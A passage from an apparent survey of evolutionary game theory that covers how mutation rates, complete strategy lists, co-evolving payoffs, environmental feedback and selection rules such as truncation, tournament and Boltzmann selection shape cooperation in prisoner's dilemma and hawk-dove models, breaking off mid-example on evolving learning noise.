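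At a mutation rate of 5%, the same population evolved towards defection. The switch came at about 2.5% in the structured population and about 1.5% in the well-mixed one. A higher death rate also favoured defection. Iliopoulos and colleagues attribute both effects to players being less able to predict their partners. If 1% of players die per step, a pair lasts about 50 rounds on average, but at 10% it lasts only about five, which leaves players little time to use what they have learned about each other. At a mutation rate of 2.5% per gene, about one newborn in eight differs from its parent in at least one gene, so even relatives living side by side become less predictable. With two rounds of memory, cooperation survived more mutations per birth, and with three it survived more still. However, two rounds of memory take 21 genes instead of five, so the same number of mutations per birth is a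 much lower rate for each gene.

In the earlier example of tit for tat against always-defect, the starting mix decided which strategy took over, but here it apparently did not decide the outcome. Runs that began from each of 16 different fixed strategies approached the same end state, and changing the mutation rate in the middle of a run moved the population from defection to cooperation and back. Constant mutation keeps reintroducing missing strategies, so the population can leave a state where a two-strategy model would be stuck. The mutation rate in this model determines whether one concludes that cooperation or defection prevails, although models often include mutation only as a source of novelty.

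The choice of allowed strategies also affected the result. When Iliopoulos and colleagues restricted every gene to 0 or 1, cooperation in the structured population lasted until the mutation rate approached 10%. Part of the difference may arise because a random draw from two values leaves a gene unchanged half the time. But even with the rate halved to account for this, the deterministic players still cooperated at mutation rates where the probabilistic ones defected.

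### Four strategies or all eight

Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the strategy list in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*. They ran the same game first with four hand-picked strategies from their earlier model, then with every deterministic strategy the game allows.

Each player first either announces that it will cooperate (A) or stays silent (N). This signal is cheap talk, meaning that it isn't binding and doesn't affect the payoffs. The two then play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 1 + *r* and the cooperator gets −*r*, where *r* is the strength of the dilemma. A strategy is written as three letters, for its own signal, its move against a player who announced cooperation, and its move against a silent one.

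| Strategy | Signals? | Against a signaller | Against a silent player | In the list of four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | yes | cooperates | cooperates | yes |
| ACD | yes | cooperates | defects | yes |
| ADC | yes | defects | cooperates | no |
| ADD | yes | defects | defects | yes |
| NCC | no | cooperates | cooperates | no |
| NCD | no | cooperates | defects | no |
| NDC | no | defects | cooperates | no |
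| NDD | no | defects | defects | yes |

All strategies except ACC and NDD also pay a reasoning cost, γ, in every encounter.

In a well-mixed population, defection dominated with either list once selection was strong, although the most common defector changed from ADD with four strategies to NDD with eight. The results differed much more on a 200 × 200 grid, where players meet only their four neighbours and cooperators can benefit from clustering. High cooperation fell off quickly once *r* passed about 0.15 with four strategies, but extended to about 0.3 with all eight. In both cases it required a reasoning cost below roughly 0.25.

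The difference comes largely from NDC, which Song and colleagues call suspicious cooperation. It never signals, defects against anyone who does, and cooperates with other silent players. Few modellers would think of including it. For a weak dilemma (*r* = 0.02) and a moderate reasoning cost (γ = 0.06), it takes part in this cycle:

1. NDC invades ACC. It defects against the signalling cooperators and earns 1.02 − 0.06 = 0.96 from each, while they get −0.02.
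2. NDD invades NDC. NDC players cooperate with anyone silent, so NDD earns 1.02 from each and leaves them with −0.08.
3. ACD invades NDD. It defects against silent players and so gives NDD nothing to exploit, while ACD players earn 0.94 from each other.
4. ACC replaces ACD. The two cooperate, but ACC gets 1 and ACD only 0.94, because ACC pays no reasoning cost. NDC can then invade again.

The four-strategy model cannot produce this cycle because its only strategies that exploit ACC are ADD and NDD, and both also defect against their own kind. NDC players exploit ACC but cooperate with one another, so cooperation continues for a while after the unconditional cooperators have declined. On the grid, different stages of the cycle occur in different places at once, and cooperators keep regaining territory from defectors.

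In a stronger dilemma (*r* = 0.2), cooperation does not fall steadily as the reasoning cost γ rises. At γ = 0.02, seven strategies coexist and cooperation is fairly high. At γ = 0.1, cooperation drops sharply because ADD players announce cooperation and then exploit the ACD players who believe them. At γ = 0.18, the reasoning cost makes deception unprofitable, and cooperation recovers. Above γ = 0.25, it collapses.

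Song and colleagues conclude from the full model that deceptive signalling is fragile, since NDD beats ADD by avoiding the reasoning cost. But it is questionable whether ADD should bear that cost. They justify it as the effort of making one's move depend on the other player's signal, and ADD defects whatever signal it receives. It differs from NDD only in sending a false signal, and if doing so had no cost, the two would earn the same when playing each other. The finding about NDC is safer, because NDC does condition its move on the signal and thrives despite the cost. The list of eight strategies is complete only for this game, in which players never mishear a signal, never randomise and have no memory. Song and colleagues name noisy signals and probabilistic strategies among the extensions still to try.

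### Choosing a list without hand-picking

García and Traulsen (2025) argue for complete lists in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*. They object to the usual practice of choosing a few strategies that seem relevant and reporting which one wins, because a strategy that is rare at the end of a run may still have allowed another to spread. They show how the list affects results in three well-known kinds of model.

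The mildest case is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with always-cooperate, tit for tat and always-defect. All three strategies respond at most to the opponent's last move, but so do others, such as one that cooperates once and then always defects. Two of the three chosen strategies are cooperative, so the list favours cooperation before selection begins. Adding the missing strategies modestly lowered average cooperation, but reciprocity still evolved.

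The list of allowed strategies has a more dramatic effect in models of punishment in groups. In a public goods game, members can pay into a common pool, which grows and is then divided equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. An earlier model had cooperators, defectors, cooperators who pay to punish defectors, and loners who stay out for a small guaranteed income. Punishers became the most abundant type, and cooperation was high. But only cooperators could punish, and they could punish only defectors, although experiments with people have found defectors who punish cooperators. If anyone can punish anyone, there are 24 strategies (three ways to behave, times eight choices of whom to punish), and cooperation collapses. If loners can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain and cooperation is high again.

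The third example is indirect reciprocity, in which players help or refuse to help strangers according to their reputations. With one fixed norm for judging others, players choose among four rules of action, and cooperation can be high. If players can also evolve any of 16 norms, there are 64 combinations of norm and action rule, and cooperation collapses. Players with different norms can behave identically and earn the same payoffs for a time, so the mix of norms drifts until the ones that sustained cooperation are gone.

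García and Traulsen recommend three principles in place of hand-picking strategies. A modeller should include all strategies of the same computational complexity, so that a list with one way of using a given memory contains every way of using it. The modeller should also specify the interaction the model represents, including who can observe and affect whom. And the model's assumptions should connect to regularities observed in real behaviour. The first principle is not enough by itself, because in the punishment example the lists of nine and 24 strategies are both complete under their own assumptions. If the game represents a group hunt, the modeller has to ask whether somebody who stayed at home could know who had shirked, and whether the hunters would punish him for staying away.

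A complete list soon grows too long to analyse by hand, so García and Traulsen suggest simulating the large set first and then working out the mathematics for the few strategies that matter. They still consider small models useful, provided someone checks the results against an unbiased list. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) had already used such a list in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, for players who take turns and make mistakes. They included every automaton with one or two states and found that populations settled into always-defect, GRIM, or a cooperative alliance of several strategies. The most common strategy in the alliance retaliates once and then offers cooperation again.

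Extending the list of allowed strategies further does not produce a final winner. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) connects simulations with the theoretical result that, if the set of strategies is unlimited, every equilibrium has some sequence of mutants that can undermine it. Populations then keep moving between more and less cooperative states, however the modeller encodes the strategies. The stability of Lindgren's memory-4 strategies is therefore relative to the mutants his strings could produce.

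## Payoffs that evolve together with strategies

In all the models so far, payoffs stayed the same for the whole run, but in nature they can change. For example, a bacterium may evolve a better way of absorbing a nutrient that its neighbours release, and so gain more from their cooperation. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let mutation and selection act on payoffs as well as on memory-one strategies. Cooperation collapsed even though the possible reward for mutual cooperation rose.

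### Two kinds of mutation

Stewart and Plotkin use the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma with two parameters. A player who cooperates incurs a cost *C* and gives the other player a benefit *B*. Two cooperators therefore earn *B* − *C* each, and two defectors earn 0. If only one player cooperates, the defector earns *B* and the cooperator loses *C*.

Each of the 100 players has its own strategy and its own values of *B* and *C*. A mutation changes either the strategy or the payoffs, never both. A strategy mutation replaces all four probabilities with random ones. A payoff mutation moves *B* up or down by at most 0.1 and adjusts *C* to preserve the relation

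$$B = \gamma C + k$$

where $\gamma$ is the extra benefit that comes with each extra unit of cost. In the main simulations $\gamma$ is 1.25, and the players start with *B* = 3 and *C* = 1, which makes *k* 1.75. A payoff mutation affects only the player who carries it, so two players in the same match can have different costs and benefits.

Strategies and payoffs spread together, by the imitation rule from the first section. Mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Stewart and Plotkin first let only the strategies evolve, until the frequencies of the different types settled, and then added payoff mutations at the same rate. Cooperation dominated until payoffs began to mutate. Costs and benefits then both rose, and defection soon took over in most of the 100,000 simulated populations.

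### Which strategies resist invasion

To explain the collapse, we need to know which strategies can persist at given payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy evolutionarily robust if, once everyone uses it, selection favours no rare mutant. This condition is weaker than evolutionary stability because it allows ties. Ties are common among memory-one strategies. For example, always-cooperate ties with tit for tat, so it can drift into a tit-for-tat population.

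When selection is strong, a strategy is robust if no opponent earns a higher long-run average payoff against it than it earns against itself. These payoffs can be calculated from the two strategies' probabilities, which determine how often each of the four outcomes of a round occurs. Stewart and Plotkin prove that, apart from a class that populations quickly lose through drift, only three types of strategy can be robust. Self-cooperators keep cooperating with their own kind, self-defectors keep defecting, and self-alternators take turns. Simulated populations spent more than 97% of their time at one of these types.

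Not every strategy of these types is robust. Let $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ be the chances that a self-cooperator cooperates after only the opponent defected, after only it defected itself, and after both defected. In the donation game it is robust if

$$p_3 < \frac{B}{C}\,(1-p_2) \quad\text{and}\quad p_4 < \left(\frac{B}{C}-1\right)(1-p_2)$$

Both conditions limit how forgiving the strategy can be, and both become stricter as *B*/*C* falls. For example, a forgiving tit for tat that cooperates after a defection with probability *x* is robust only if *x* is below 1 − *C*/*B*. The corresponding conditions for self-defectors become looser as *B*/*C* falls.

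A cooperative population drifts among self-cooperating strategies. The fewer of these strategies are robust, the sooner the population reaches one that defectors can exploit. Stewart and Plotkin used the share of robust strategies within each type to predict how much time a population spends in that type, and the predictions matched the simulations well.

### Why larger rewards undermine cooperation

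In the illustrative table below, the left column has Stewart and Plotkin's starting payoffs, and the right column has later payoffs that satisfy the same relation between *B* and *C*. The last three rows follow from Stewart and Plotkin's conditions for robustness.

| | *B* = 3, *C* = 1 | *B* = 8, *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two cooperators earns | 2 | 3 |
| A lone defector earns | 3 | 8 |
| A lone cooperator earns | −1 | −5 |
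| Benefit divided by cost | 3 | 1.6 |
| Always-defect earns against win-stay, lose-shift | 1.5 | 4 |
| A robust tit for tat can forgive up to | 67% of defections | 37.5% of defections |
| Share of self-cooperators that are robust | 71% | 26% |
| Share of self-defectors that are robust | 13% | 27% |

The collapse happens in four steps:

1. At first nearly everyone cooperates and earns *B* − *C*. A mutant whose benefit is 0.1 higher pays 0.08 more in costs, so it earns 0.02 more per round from every opponent. Payoffs add up over 99 opponents, which gives the mutant an 86% chance of taking over at the selection strength used here, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant.
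2. Many such mutations raise the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 3. They also raise the gain from defecting against a cooperator, which always equals *C*, from 1 to 5.
3. Punishments that used to deter defection become too weak. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates with always-defect every second round, so the defector averages *B*/2. At the start that is 1.5, less than the 2 that cooperators earn among themselves, but later it is 4 against 3.
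4. Defectors take over. Once everyone defects, everyone earns 0 whatever *B* and *C* are, so selection no longer acts on the payoffs and cannot bring the cost back down.

The average payoff can fall even though cooperators could now earn more. A population that cooperates 90% of the time at the starting payoffs averages 1.8 points per round. At the later payoffs, it would have to cooperate 60% of the time to do as well. In the simulations, average payoffs often declined, depending on $\gamma$.

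In a further experiment, Stewart and Plotkin let the game change too. They added mutations that allow a lone cooperator to recover a share *a* of the benefit, so that it earns *aB* − *C* instead of −*C*. If *a* exceeds *C*/*B*, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector. Cooperation gave way to defection as before, but then *a* rose to its maximum of 1 and alternating strategies took over. At *a* = 1, two players who take turns defecting average *B* − *C*/2 each, more than the *B* − *C* from steady cooperation.

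### When the collapse does not follow

The collapse depends on how costs and benefits are linked. It also occurred with $\gamma$ at 1.5, 1.75 and 2, but if *B* can rise while *C* stays fixed, cooperation remains stable because the ratio of *B* to *C* improves. If $\gamma$ is below 1, a higher benefit comes with a larger increase in cost, so selection favours lower values of both. With $\gamma$ = 0.75, populations that began by defecting at *B* = 6 and *C* = 5 moved to cooperation.

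The result also depends on who receives the benefit. In the main model, a mutant with a higher *B* and *C* gains more from other players' cooperation and bears a higher cost for its own. In one variant, *B* is instead the benefit that a player provides to its opponent. The same mutant then bears the extra cost while its opponents get the extra benefit, so selection works against it. This reversed the main model's result, and cooperation became more common, although cooperating pairs earned less. The variant is arguably the more natural reading of a donation game, in which one player bears a cost to help another.

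The main model fits cases in which players evolve to make better use of help. Stewart and Plotkin's example is marine bacteria that share siderophores, molecules that collect iron. A mutation that improves iron uptake brings a larger benefit and a higher metabolic cost. The example fits the model imperfectly, since players in the model incur *C* only when they cooperate, while a bacterium that releases no siderophores would presumably still bear the metabolic cost of its better uptake. Stewart and Plotkin suggested testing the theory with a natural experiment on such microbes, according to *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014), a University of Pennsylvania press release.

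Cooperation still collapsed when selection was weak, when strategies mutated in small steps, and when payoff mutations were a thousand times rarer than strategy mutations. But these simulations all used 100 players and rare mutation. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) kept payoffs fixed and varied the population size and mutation rate. With 100 players and rare mutation, many donation games stayed at low payoffs. With 1,000 players, strong selection and a mutation rate between 0.5% and 5%, populations cooperated nearly all the time, even when the cost of cooperating was 95% of the benefit. In Stewart and Plotkin's main model, the cost is always below 80% of the benefit.

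Nowak attributes the difference to how populations enter and leave cooperation. Frequent mutation supplies the strict reciprocators that can invade defectors. In large populations, it also keeps strategies varied, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. A lower benefit-to-cost ratio therefore need not reduce cooperation in such populations. Whether cooperation would still collapse there if payoffs evolved is an open question.

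Models with fixed payoffs might suggest that a high ratio of benefit to cost produces cooperation. Stewart and Plotkin's result is compatible with this, but it also shows that a cooperative population may not keep the ratio high. Cooperation can also undermine other conditions that favour it. In Akçay's *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, cooperation evolves when individuals make few random social connections, but it then selects for more random connections, which cause it to collapse. Making connections costly can prevent this, though the costs may cancel some or all of the gains from cooperation.

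### A temptation that changes for everyone

In Stewart and Plotkin's model, payoffs belong to individuals and change through selection. Lee, Holme and Wu (2010), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structures in Multiadaptive Games*, instead let the whole population's behaviour set a payoff that everyone shares. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns the temptation *b*, and all other payoffs are 0. After each step, the temptation changes according to

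$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha\left(\rho_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of cooperators and $\alpha$ is the strength of the feedback. The rule represents the assumption that defection is more tempting in a prosperous society. With $\alpha$ = 4, a population with 80% cooperators raises *b* by 1.2 in one step, and one with 20% lowers it by the same amount.

The 10,000 agents live on a grid, and each has one extra link that it can redirect. When an agent copies a more successful neighbour, it also moves its extra link to that neighbour's long-range contact. Lee and colleagues call the model a multiadaptive game because strategies, links and payoffs all change.

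The outcome depended on the initial temptation, *b*. When it was below about 2, the population settled at half cooperators. A run that began with *b* = 1.3 ended with stable cooperation even though *b* had risen to near 2.6. When *b* began at 7, cooperation died out. Between these starting values, a run could end with everyone, half or nobody cooperating. Runs that began at 3.5 typically ended in full cooperation. The high temptation first reduced the number of cooperators, which pushed *b* below 1 and made cooperation profitable. Cooperators then gathered around a well-connected agent and took over before the temptation rose again.

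Full cooperation in this model is fragile. Once no defectors remain, *b* keeps rising, but nobody can exploit it because the model has no mutation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that defecting mutants would upset this state. Full cooperation also required links that could move, and on a fixed network cooperation stayed at an intermediate level. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025), which combines changing games with reputations, cooperation could survive mutation if mutation was rare enough.

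When half the agents cooperate in such a model, that level comes from the feedback rule, because *b* can stop changing only there. The final temptation does not explain how much cooperation there is. Perc and Szolnoki think the biggest challenge for models of this kind may be to add a second evolving property without directly promoting cooperation. A feedback rule with a target level of cooperation comes close to promoting it directly.

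### Cycles between a rich and a depleted environment

In *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) model a game in which players' behaviour changes a shared resource, which in turn changes their payoffs. A tragedy of the commons occurs when individuals pursuing their own interest use up something they all depend on. The state of the resource, *n*, runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). Cooperators restore it and defectors degrade it.

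In a replete environment, players face the usual prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a depleted one, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting are swapped, so cooperation always pays more. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two games. If cooperators restore the resource twice as fast as defectors degrade it, the share of cooperators *x* and the resource follow

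$$\varepsilon\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(1+x)(1-2n), \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = n(1-n)(3x-1)$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes strategies change faster relative to the resource. Cooperation spreads while the resource is less than half full, and the resource recovers while more than a third of the population cooperates. Starting from a depleted environment full of defectors, cooperators spread and restore the resource. Defection then becomes profitable and spreads, the resource declines, and the cycle repeats. The size of the swings depends on the starting point.

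These cycles make it hard to attribute cooperation to particular payoffs, because a population cooperates almost fully at some times and hardly at all at others under the same rules. But the share of cooperators must average exactly one third over each cycle, whatever the payoffs, for the resource to return to its earlier level. If cooperators restored the resource four times as fast as defectors degraded it, the average would be one fifth.

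If the two games are not mirror images, payoffs determine whether the cycles grow or die out. Let the subscript 1 mark the payoffs in the replete environment and 0 those in the depleted one. The swings grow when

$$\frac{P_1-S_1}{T_1-R_1} > \frac{S_0-P_0}{R_0-T_0}$$

and the population then spends ever longer near each extreme. In one of Weitz and colleagues' examples, the left side is 0.50 and the right side 0.17, so the swings grow. In another the values are 0.33 and 0.63, and the population settles at an intermediate level of resource. The numerator on the right is the advantage of cooperating when others defect in a depleted environment. Weitz and colleagues conclude that raising it can help avert the tragedy.

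In some versions of the model, cooperators and defectors coexist stably, but there are too few cooperators to restore the depleted resource. A larger reward for lone cooperators can raise the share of cooperators above the level needed for recovery. As the resource recovers, cooperating becomes less attractive, and the share settles at that level, where the resource stops changing.

In Weitz and colleagues' model, the speed of the feedback does not affect whether cycles persist, but it can in other models. In the model from *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), resources vary from place to place, and an equilibrium replaces the cycles if resources change fast enough.

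### When the final payoffs give the wrong prediction

Recent work removes the resource and makes payoffs depend directly on the level of cooperation. In *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Quetti, Civilini and colleagues, 2025), the population plays a mixture of two games, and the weight of the second game equals the share of cooperators. The population can settle at a mix of cooperators and defectors that would be unstable if the payoffs were fixed at their values there. Quetti and colleagues call these cases chimera games.

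The following payoffs, chosen as an illustration, produce one. Each entry is what the first-named player earns.

| | First game | Second game | Mixture with one third cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperator meets defector | 1/4 | −1 | −1/6 |
| Defector meets cooperator | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Defector meets defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a third of the population cooperates, cooperators and defectors both average 2/9. If the share of cooperators shifts slightly, it returns to one third, because the payoffs respond: extra cooperators make defection more rewarding, and a shortage makes it less so. If the payoffs in the last column were fixed, one third would instead be a tipping point. Cooperation would take over with slightly more cooperators and die out with slightly fewer. A researcher who measured the payoffs at this point and treated them as fixed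 would therefore wrongly predict that the mixture could not last.

Cooperation can also make further cooperation more rewarding, in which case Quetti and colleagues find no stable mixture. If payoffs respond to past rather than present cooperation, a long enough delay can turn a stable mixture into continuing cycles.

*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) analyses games in which the return on contributions depends on how many group members contribute. When mutation is rare and payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom, the long-run average share of cooperators depends on the return when everyone contributes. The returns at lower levels of cooperation cancel out, so most of the feedback has no effect on this average.

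## One game under different selection rules

The outcome of a simulation can depend on how the modeller chooses parents, even when payoffs stay fixed. The hawk-dove game shows this because its equilibrium is a mixture of two types that only some selection rules maintain. *Evolutionary games* (2018) traces the game to a 1974 paper by Maynard Smith. Biologists valued the game because it explains how animals with lethal teeth or horns can persist through selection on individuals, without assuming that they hold back for the good of the group.

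### A stable mixture of hawks and doves

Two animals compete for a prize worth *V*. A hawk fights for it, and a dove withdraws if the other animal attacks. A hawk that meets a dove therefore takes the whole prize, while two doves share it. When two hawks fight, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that costs *C*, so each averages (*V* − *C*)/2. The interesting case is *C* > *V*, where a fight costs more than the prize is worth. With *V* = 7 and *C* = 10, the payoffs are:

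| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (*V* − *C*)/2 = −1.5 | *V* = 7 |
| **Dove** | 0 | *V*/2 = 3.5 |

If a share $x$ of a large, well-mixed population are hawks, the average payoffs are

$$f_H = \frac{V-C}{2}\,x + V(1-x), \qquad f_D = \frac{V}{2}(1-x)$$

and the difference is

$$f_H - f_D = \frac{V - Cx}{2}$$

Hawks earn more than doves when $x$ is below *V*/*C*, and doves earn more when it is above. At *V*/*C* (70% here), both types earn the same. If either type falls below its share at that point, it earns more than the other, which brings the population back. This mix is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could earn more by switching. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) notes that a single strategy that plays hawk with probability *V*/*C* and dove otherwise is an equilibrium too. The examples below use only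 agents that always play the same move.

### Proportional copying and keeping the top half

Copying in proportion to payoff moves the population towards 70% hawks, as the replicator equation predicts. In a simulation with separate generations, the modeller first has to add a constant to all payoffs, because an agent cannot have a negative number of offspring. The middle column below uses a constant of 2. In the right column, the lower-scoring half of the population dies and every agent in the top half leaves two copies.

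| Generation | Hawks, copying in proportion to payoff | Hawks, keeping and doubling the top half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 80% |
| 3 | 44% | 60% |
| 4 | 51% | 100% |
| 10 | 68% | 100% |

At 20% hawks, hawks average 5.3 points and doves 2.8. The top half of the population contains all the hawks and enough doves to fill the remaining places, so doubling it gives 40% hawks. Hawks still do better at 40%, so their share doubles again to 80%. At 80%, doves lead by 0.7 to 0.2, so their share doubles from 20% to 40%, leaving 60% hawks. Hawks then lead by 1.9 to 1.4 and are numerous enough to fill the whole top half, so the doves disappear.

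The final all-hawk state is not an equilibrium of the game, because hawks average −1.5 points while a lone dove would get 0. Mutation would bring doves back only briefly. In a population of 100, the descendants of one mutant dove would double each generation until there were 32. Hawks, at 68%, would then score slightly more than doves and fill the top half again. A modeller who saw only this result might conclude that fighting scores higher than withdrawing, although withdrawing scores higher in a population of hawks.

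The example assumes that all agents of one type score the same. This is true if every agent meets every other and each encounter gives exactly the average payoff. If agents meet only a few opponents, or injuries depend on luck, some doves will outscore some hawks even when hawks do better on average, and the top half will contain both types. *Worst-case control via linear programming* (2024) examines a related rule with a fixed survival threshold and describes how this variation in scores vanishes as the population grows. The simplification is therefore most accurate for large populations with many encounters per agent.

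### Why some rules miss the equilibrium

Proportional copying works because a small lead in payoff produces a small change in the population. With the payoffs above, hawks lead by 2.5 points when they are 20% of the population but by only 0.05 when they are 69%, so their share grows more slowly as it nears 70%. Under the keep-half rule, only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.05 has the same effect as a lead of 2.5, and the hawks' share overshoots 70%.

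Replacing fewer agents does not solve the problem. Suppose the worst 10% of the population die in each generation and copies of the best 10% replace them. If hawks start at 25% of the population, their share rises by ten percentage points per generation until it reaches 65%, then alternates between 75% and 65% forever.

Ficici and colleagues compared proportional copying with six other methods of selection in simple games whose equilibrium is a stable mixture of this kind. Five of the six failed to reach the equilibrium at any setting:

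- Truncation selection replaces the lowest-scoring agents with copies of the highest-scoring ones, as in the two examples above.
- (μ,λ) selection produces λ offspring in each generation and keeps the best μ of them as the next parents.
- (μ+λ) selection does the same, but lets the old parents compete with the offspring for a place.
- Linear ranking sorts the agents by score and gives each a number of offspring that depends on its rank.
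- Tournament selection repeatedly draws a few agents at random and copies the one with the highest score.

Depending on the method and the game, the populations settled at points that have no justification in game theory, cycled, or behaved chaotically. For example, in a tournament between two agents with *V* = 7 and *C* = 10, the share of hawks in a large population starts at 20%, moves through 36%, 59%, 83%, 69%, 91%, 82% and 67%, and does not settle afterwards.

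The sixth method, Boltzmann selection, copies agents in proportion to $e^{\beta\pi}$, where $\pi$ is an agent's payoff and $\beta$ is the selection strength, so the size of a payoff lead matters. Ficici and colleagues found that it reaches the equilibrium if selection is weak enough and otherwise produces cycles or chaos. In the present example, the limit is $\beta$ ≈ 1.9. Near the equilibrium of 70% hawks, each generation multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $1 - 1.05\beta$. At $\beta$ = 1.5 this factor is about −0.6, so the population overshoots by less each time and settles. Above the limit, the factor is below −1 and the overshoots grow. At $\beta$ = 3, a population that starts at 65% hawks moves to 80%, 48%, 96%, 33% and 99% over the next five generations.

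These results matter for models built to study other questions. For example, Axelrod's genetic algorithm magnified small leads when scores were nearly equal, so it also lacked the selection pressure that weakens as scores converge and lets a population settle into a stable mixture. Cycles in such a simulation may come from the game, as in the tragedy-of-the-commons model of Weitz and colleagues, or from the selection rule. Running the same game with proportional copying is one way to tell which.

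### Do the predictions hold in finite populations?

The prediction of stable mixtures assumes an infinitely large population. In three papers from 1995 to 1998, David Fogel and colleagues questioned whether it has any value for real populations. They simulated a hawk-dove game in which two hawks average −25 points each, a hawk gets 50 from a dove, a dove gets 0 from a hawk, and two doves average 15 each. The equilibrium is 7/12, or 58.3% hawks. They started their populations at exactly this proportion, but the populations moved away from it.

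In the first experiments, Fogel and colleagues replaced the worse half of the population with copies of the better half. They also let chance decide individual encounters, so that one of two fighting hawks gained 50 points and the other lost 100. Populations of 60 and 600 fluctuated in an apparently chaotic way or went through short-lived cycles, and a population of 6,000 ended with only hawks. Without chance or mutation, the population immediately became all hawks. Fogel and colleagues concluded that evolutionary game theory loses its predictive power in finite populations.

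Ficici and Pollack, in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*, blamed the selection rule instead. In a population of any size, even an infinite one, whenever hawks make up between 50% and 58.3%, they outscore the doves and fill the top half, so the next generation has no doves. Ficici and Pollack suspected that the population of 6,000 also lost its doves because each agent had so many encounters that luck averaged out.

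This explanation does not cover a later experiment, in which Fogel and colleagues copied agents in proportion to payoff and still found small but statistically significant departures from 58.3%. They used roulette-wheel selection, which gives each agent a slot on a wheel in proportion to its fitness and spins the wheel once for every offspring. One reason for a departure is that agents don't play against themselves, so in a small population a hawk has slightly fewer hawks among its possible opponents than a dove does. With 60 agents, this raises the share of hawks at which the two types earn the same payoff from 58.3% to 59.4%. Fogel and colleagues knew about this shift but compared their results with the value for an infinite population.

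To remove the shift, Ficici and Pollack let agents play against themselves. They ran populations of 60 to 900 agents for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each size. The average share of hawks was still below the equilibrium of 58.33%, at 57.8% for 60 agents and 58.30% for 900, and the difference was statistically significant at every size. Chance in the spins of the wheel causes this shortfall. With 60 agents, the share of hawks can easily miss its expected value by several percentage points in one generation. Misses in both directions are about equally likely, but a population with too few hawks takes longer to recover than one with too many, so populations spend more time below the equilibrium than above it. Ficici and Pollack calculated this effect from the probabilities of each possible next generation, and their predictions matched the simulated averages.

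Stochastic universal sampling, a method by James Baker, removes most of the error. It spins the wheel once and selects all the offspring using equally spaced pointers around it, so each type gets its expected number of copies, rounded up or down to a whole number. With this method, a population of 100 showed no significant departure from the equilibrium.

Ficici and Pollack make a good case that a finite population can follow the theory, and that the most dramatic failures came from the keep-half rule. The departures under roulette-wheel selection were tiny, and were statistically significant only because there were so many long simulations. But Fogel and colleagues wanted to know whether biologists can apply the theory to animals in the field. Animals do not reproduce by stochastic universal sampling, and Ficici and Pollack explicitly leave the biological question aside. Single runs with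 60 agents and roulette-wheel selection fluctuated widely, so a biologist who counted hawks in one small population in one year could find a share far from the prediction even if the theory was correct on average.

### Letting selection strength evolve

Under Boltzmann selection, the strength of selection can determine whether a population settles. Modellers normally set one value for all agents. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) instead made selection strength a trait that agents inherit. The study first appeared in 2025 as a preprint titled *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*.

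In this model, selection strength $\beta$ describes how an individual learns. Two players face the same one-shot game many times. At each step, one of them compares its payoff with what its other move would have earned against the partner's current move. It then switches with a probability given by the imitation rule's formula, using its own $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ makes a player's learning less noisy and more sensitive to payoff differences. A player's average payoff over many steps determines how many offspring it has, and they inherit its $\beta$ with occasional small mutations. Because reproduction depends on payoffs from many learning steps, $\beta$ evolves slowly compared with learning.

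In most prisoner's dilemmas, the learners' sensitivity $\beta$ rises forever. Defecting is always the better reply, so the more sensitive player defects more often and earns more than its partner. As everyone becomes more sensitive, defection spreads and average payoffs fall. The exceptions are games in which defecting against a cooperator gains very little. In these games, a partner switches to defection only slowly, and a player can benefit from cooperating now and then to keep its partner cooperative.

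In many snowdrift games, $\beta$ stops rising. The snowdrift game has the same structure as hawk-dove, with defectors as hawks and cooperators as doves, so each player's best reply is to do the opposite of the other. In one example from Couto and colleagues, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. If only one player cooperates, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator 0.1. Both players want to be the one who defects. The following average payoffs, calculated from the rules of the model, show what happens when learners with $\beta$ = 2 and $\beta$ = 16 meet:

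| Average payoff to | against $\beta$ = 2 | against $\beta$ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner with $\beta$ = 2** | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| **Learner with $\beta$ = 16** | 0.63 | 0.73 |

When the two types meet, the noisy learner earns 0.74 and the sensitive one only 0.63. The reason is how each behaves when it is the one cooperating:

1. Suppose the noisy learner cooperates and the sensitive one defects. Defecting too would cost the noisy learner only 0.1, so when it gets a chance to revise its move, it does so 45% of the time.
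2. Both now defect and earn nothing. The sensitive learner can gain 0.1 by cooperating, and it takes a chance to do so 83% of the time. The noisy learner would give in only 55% of the time.
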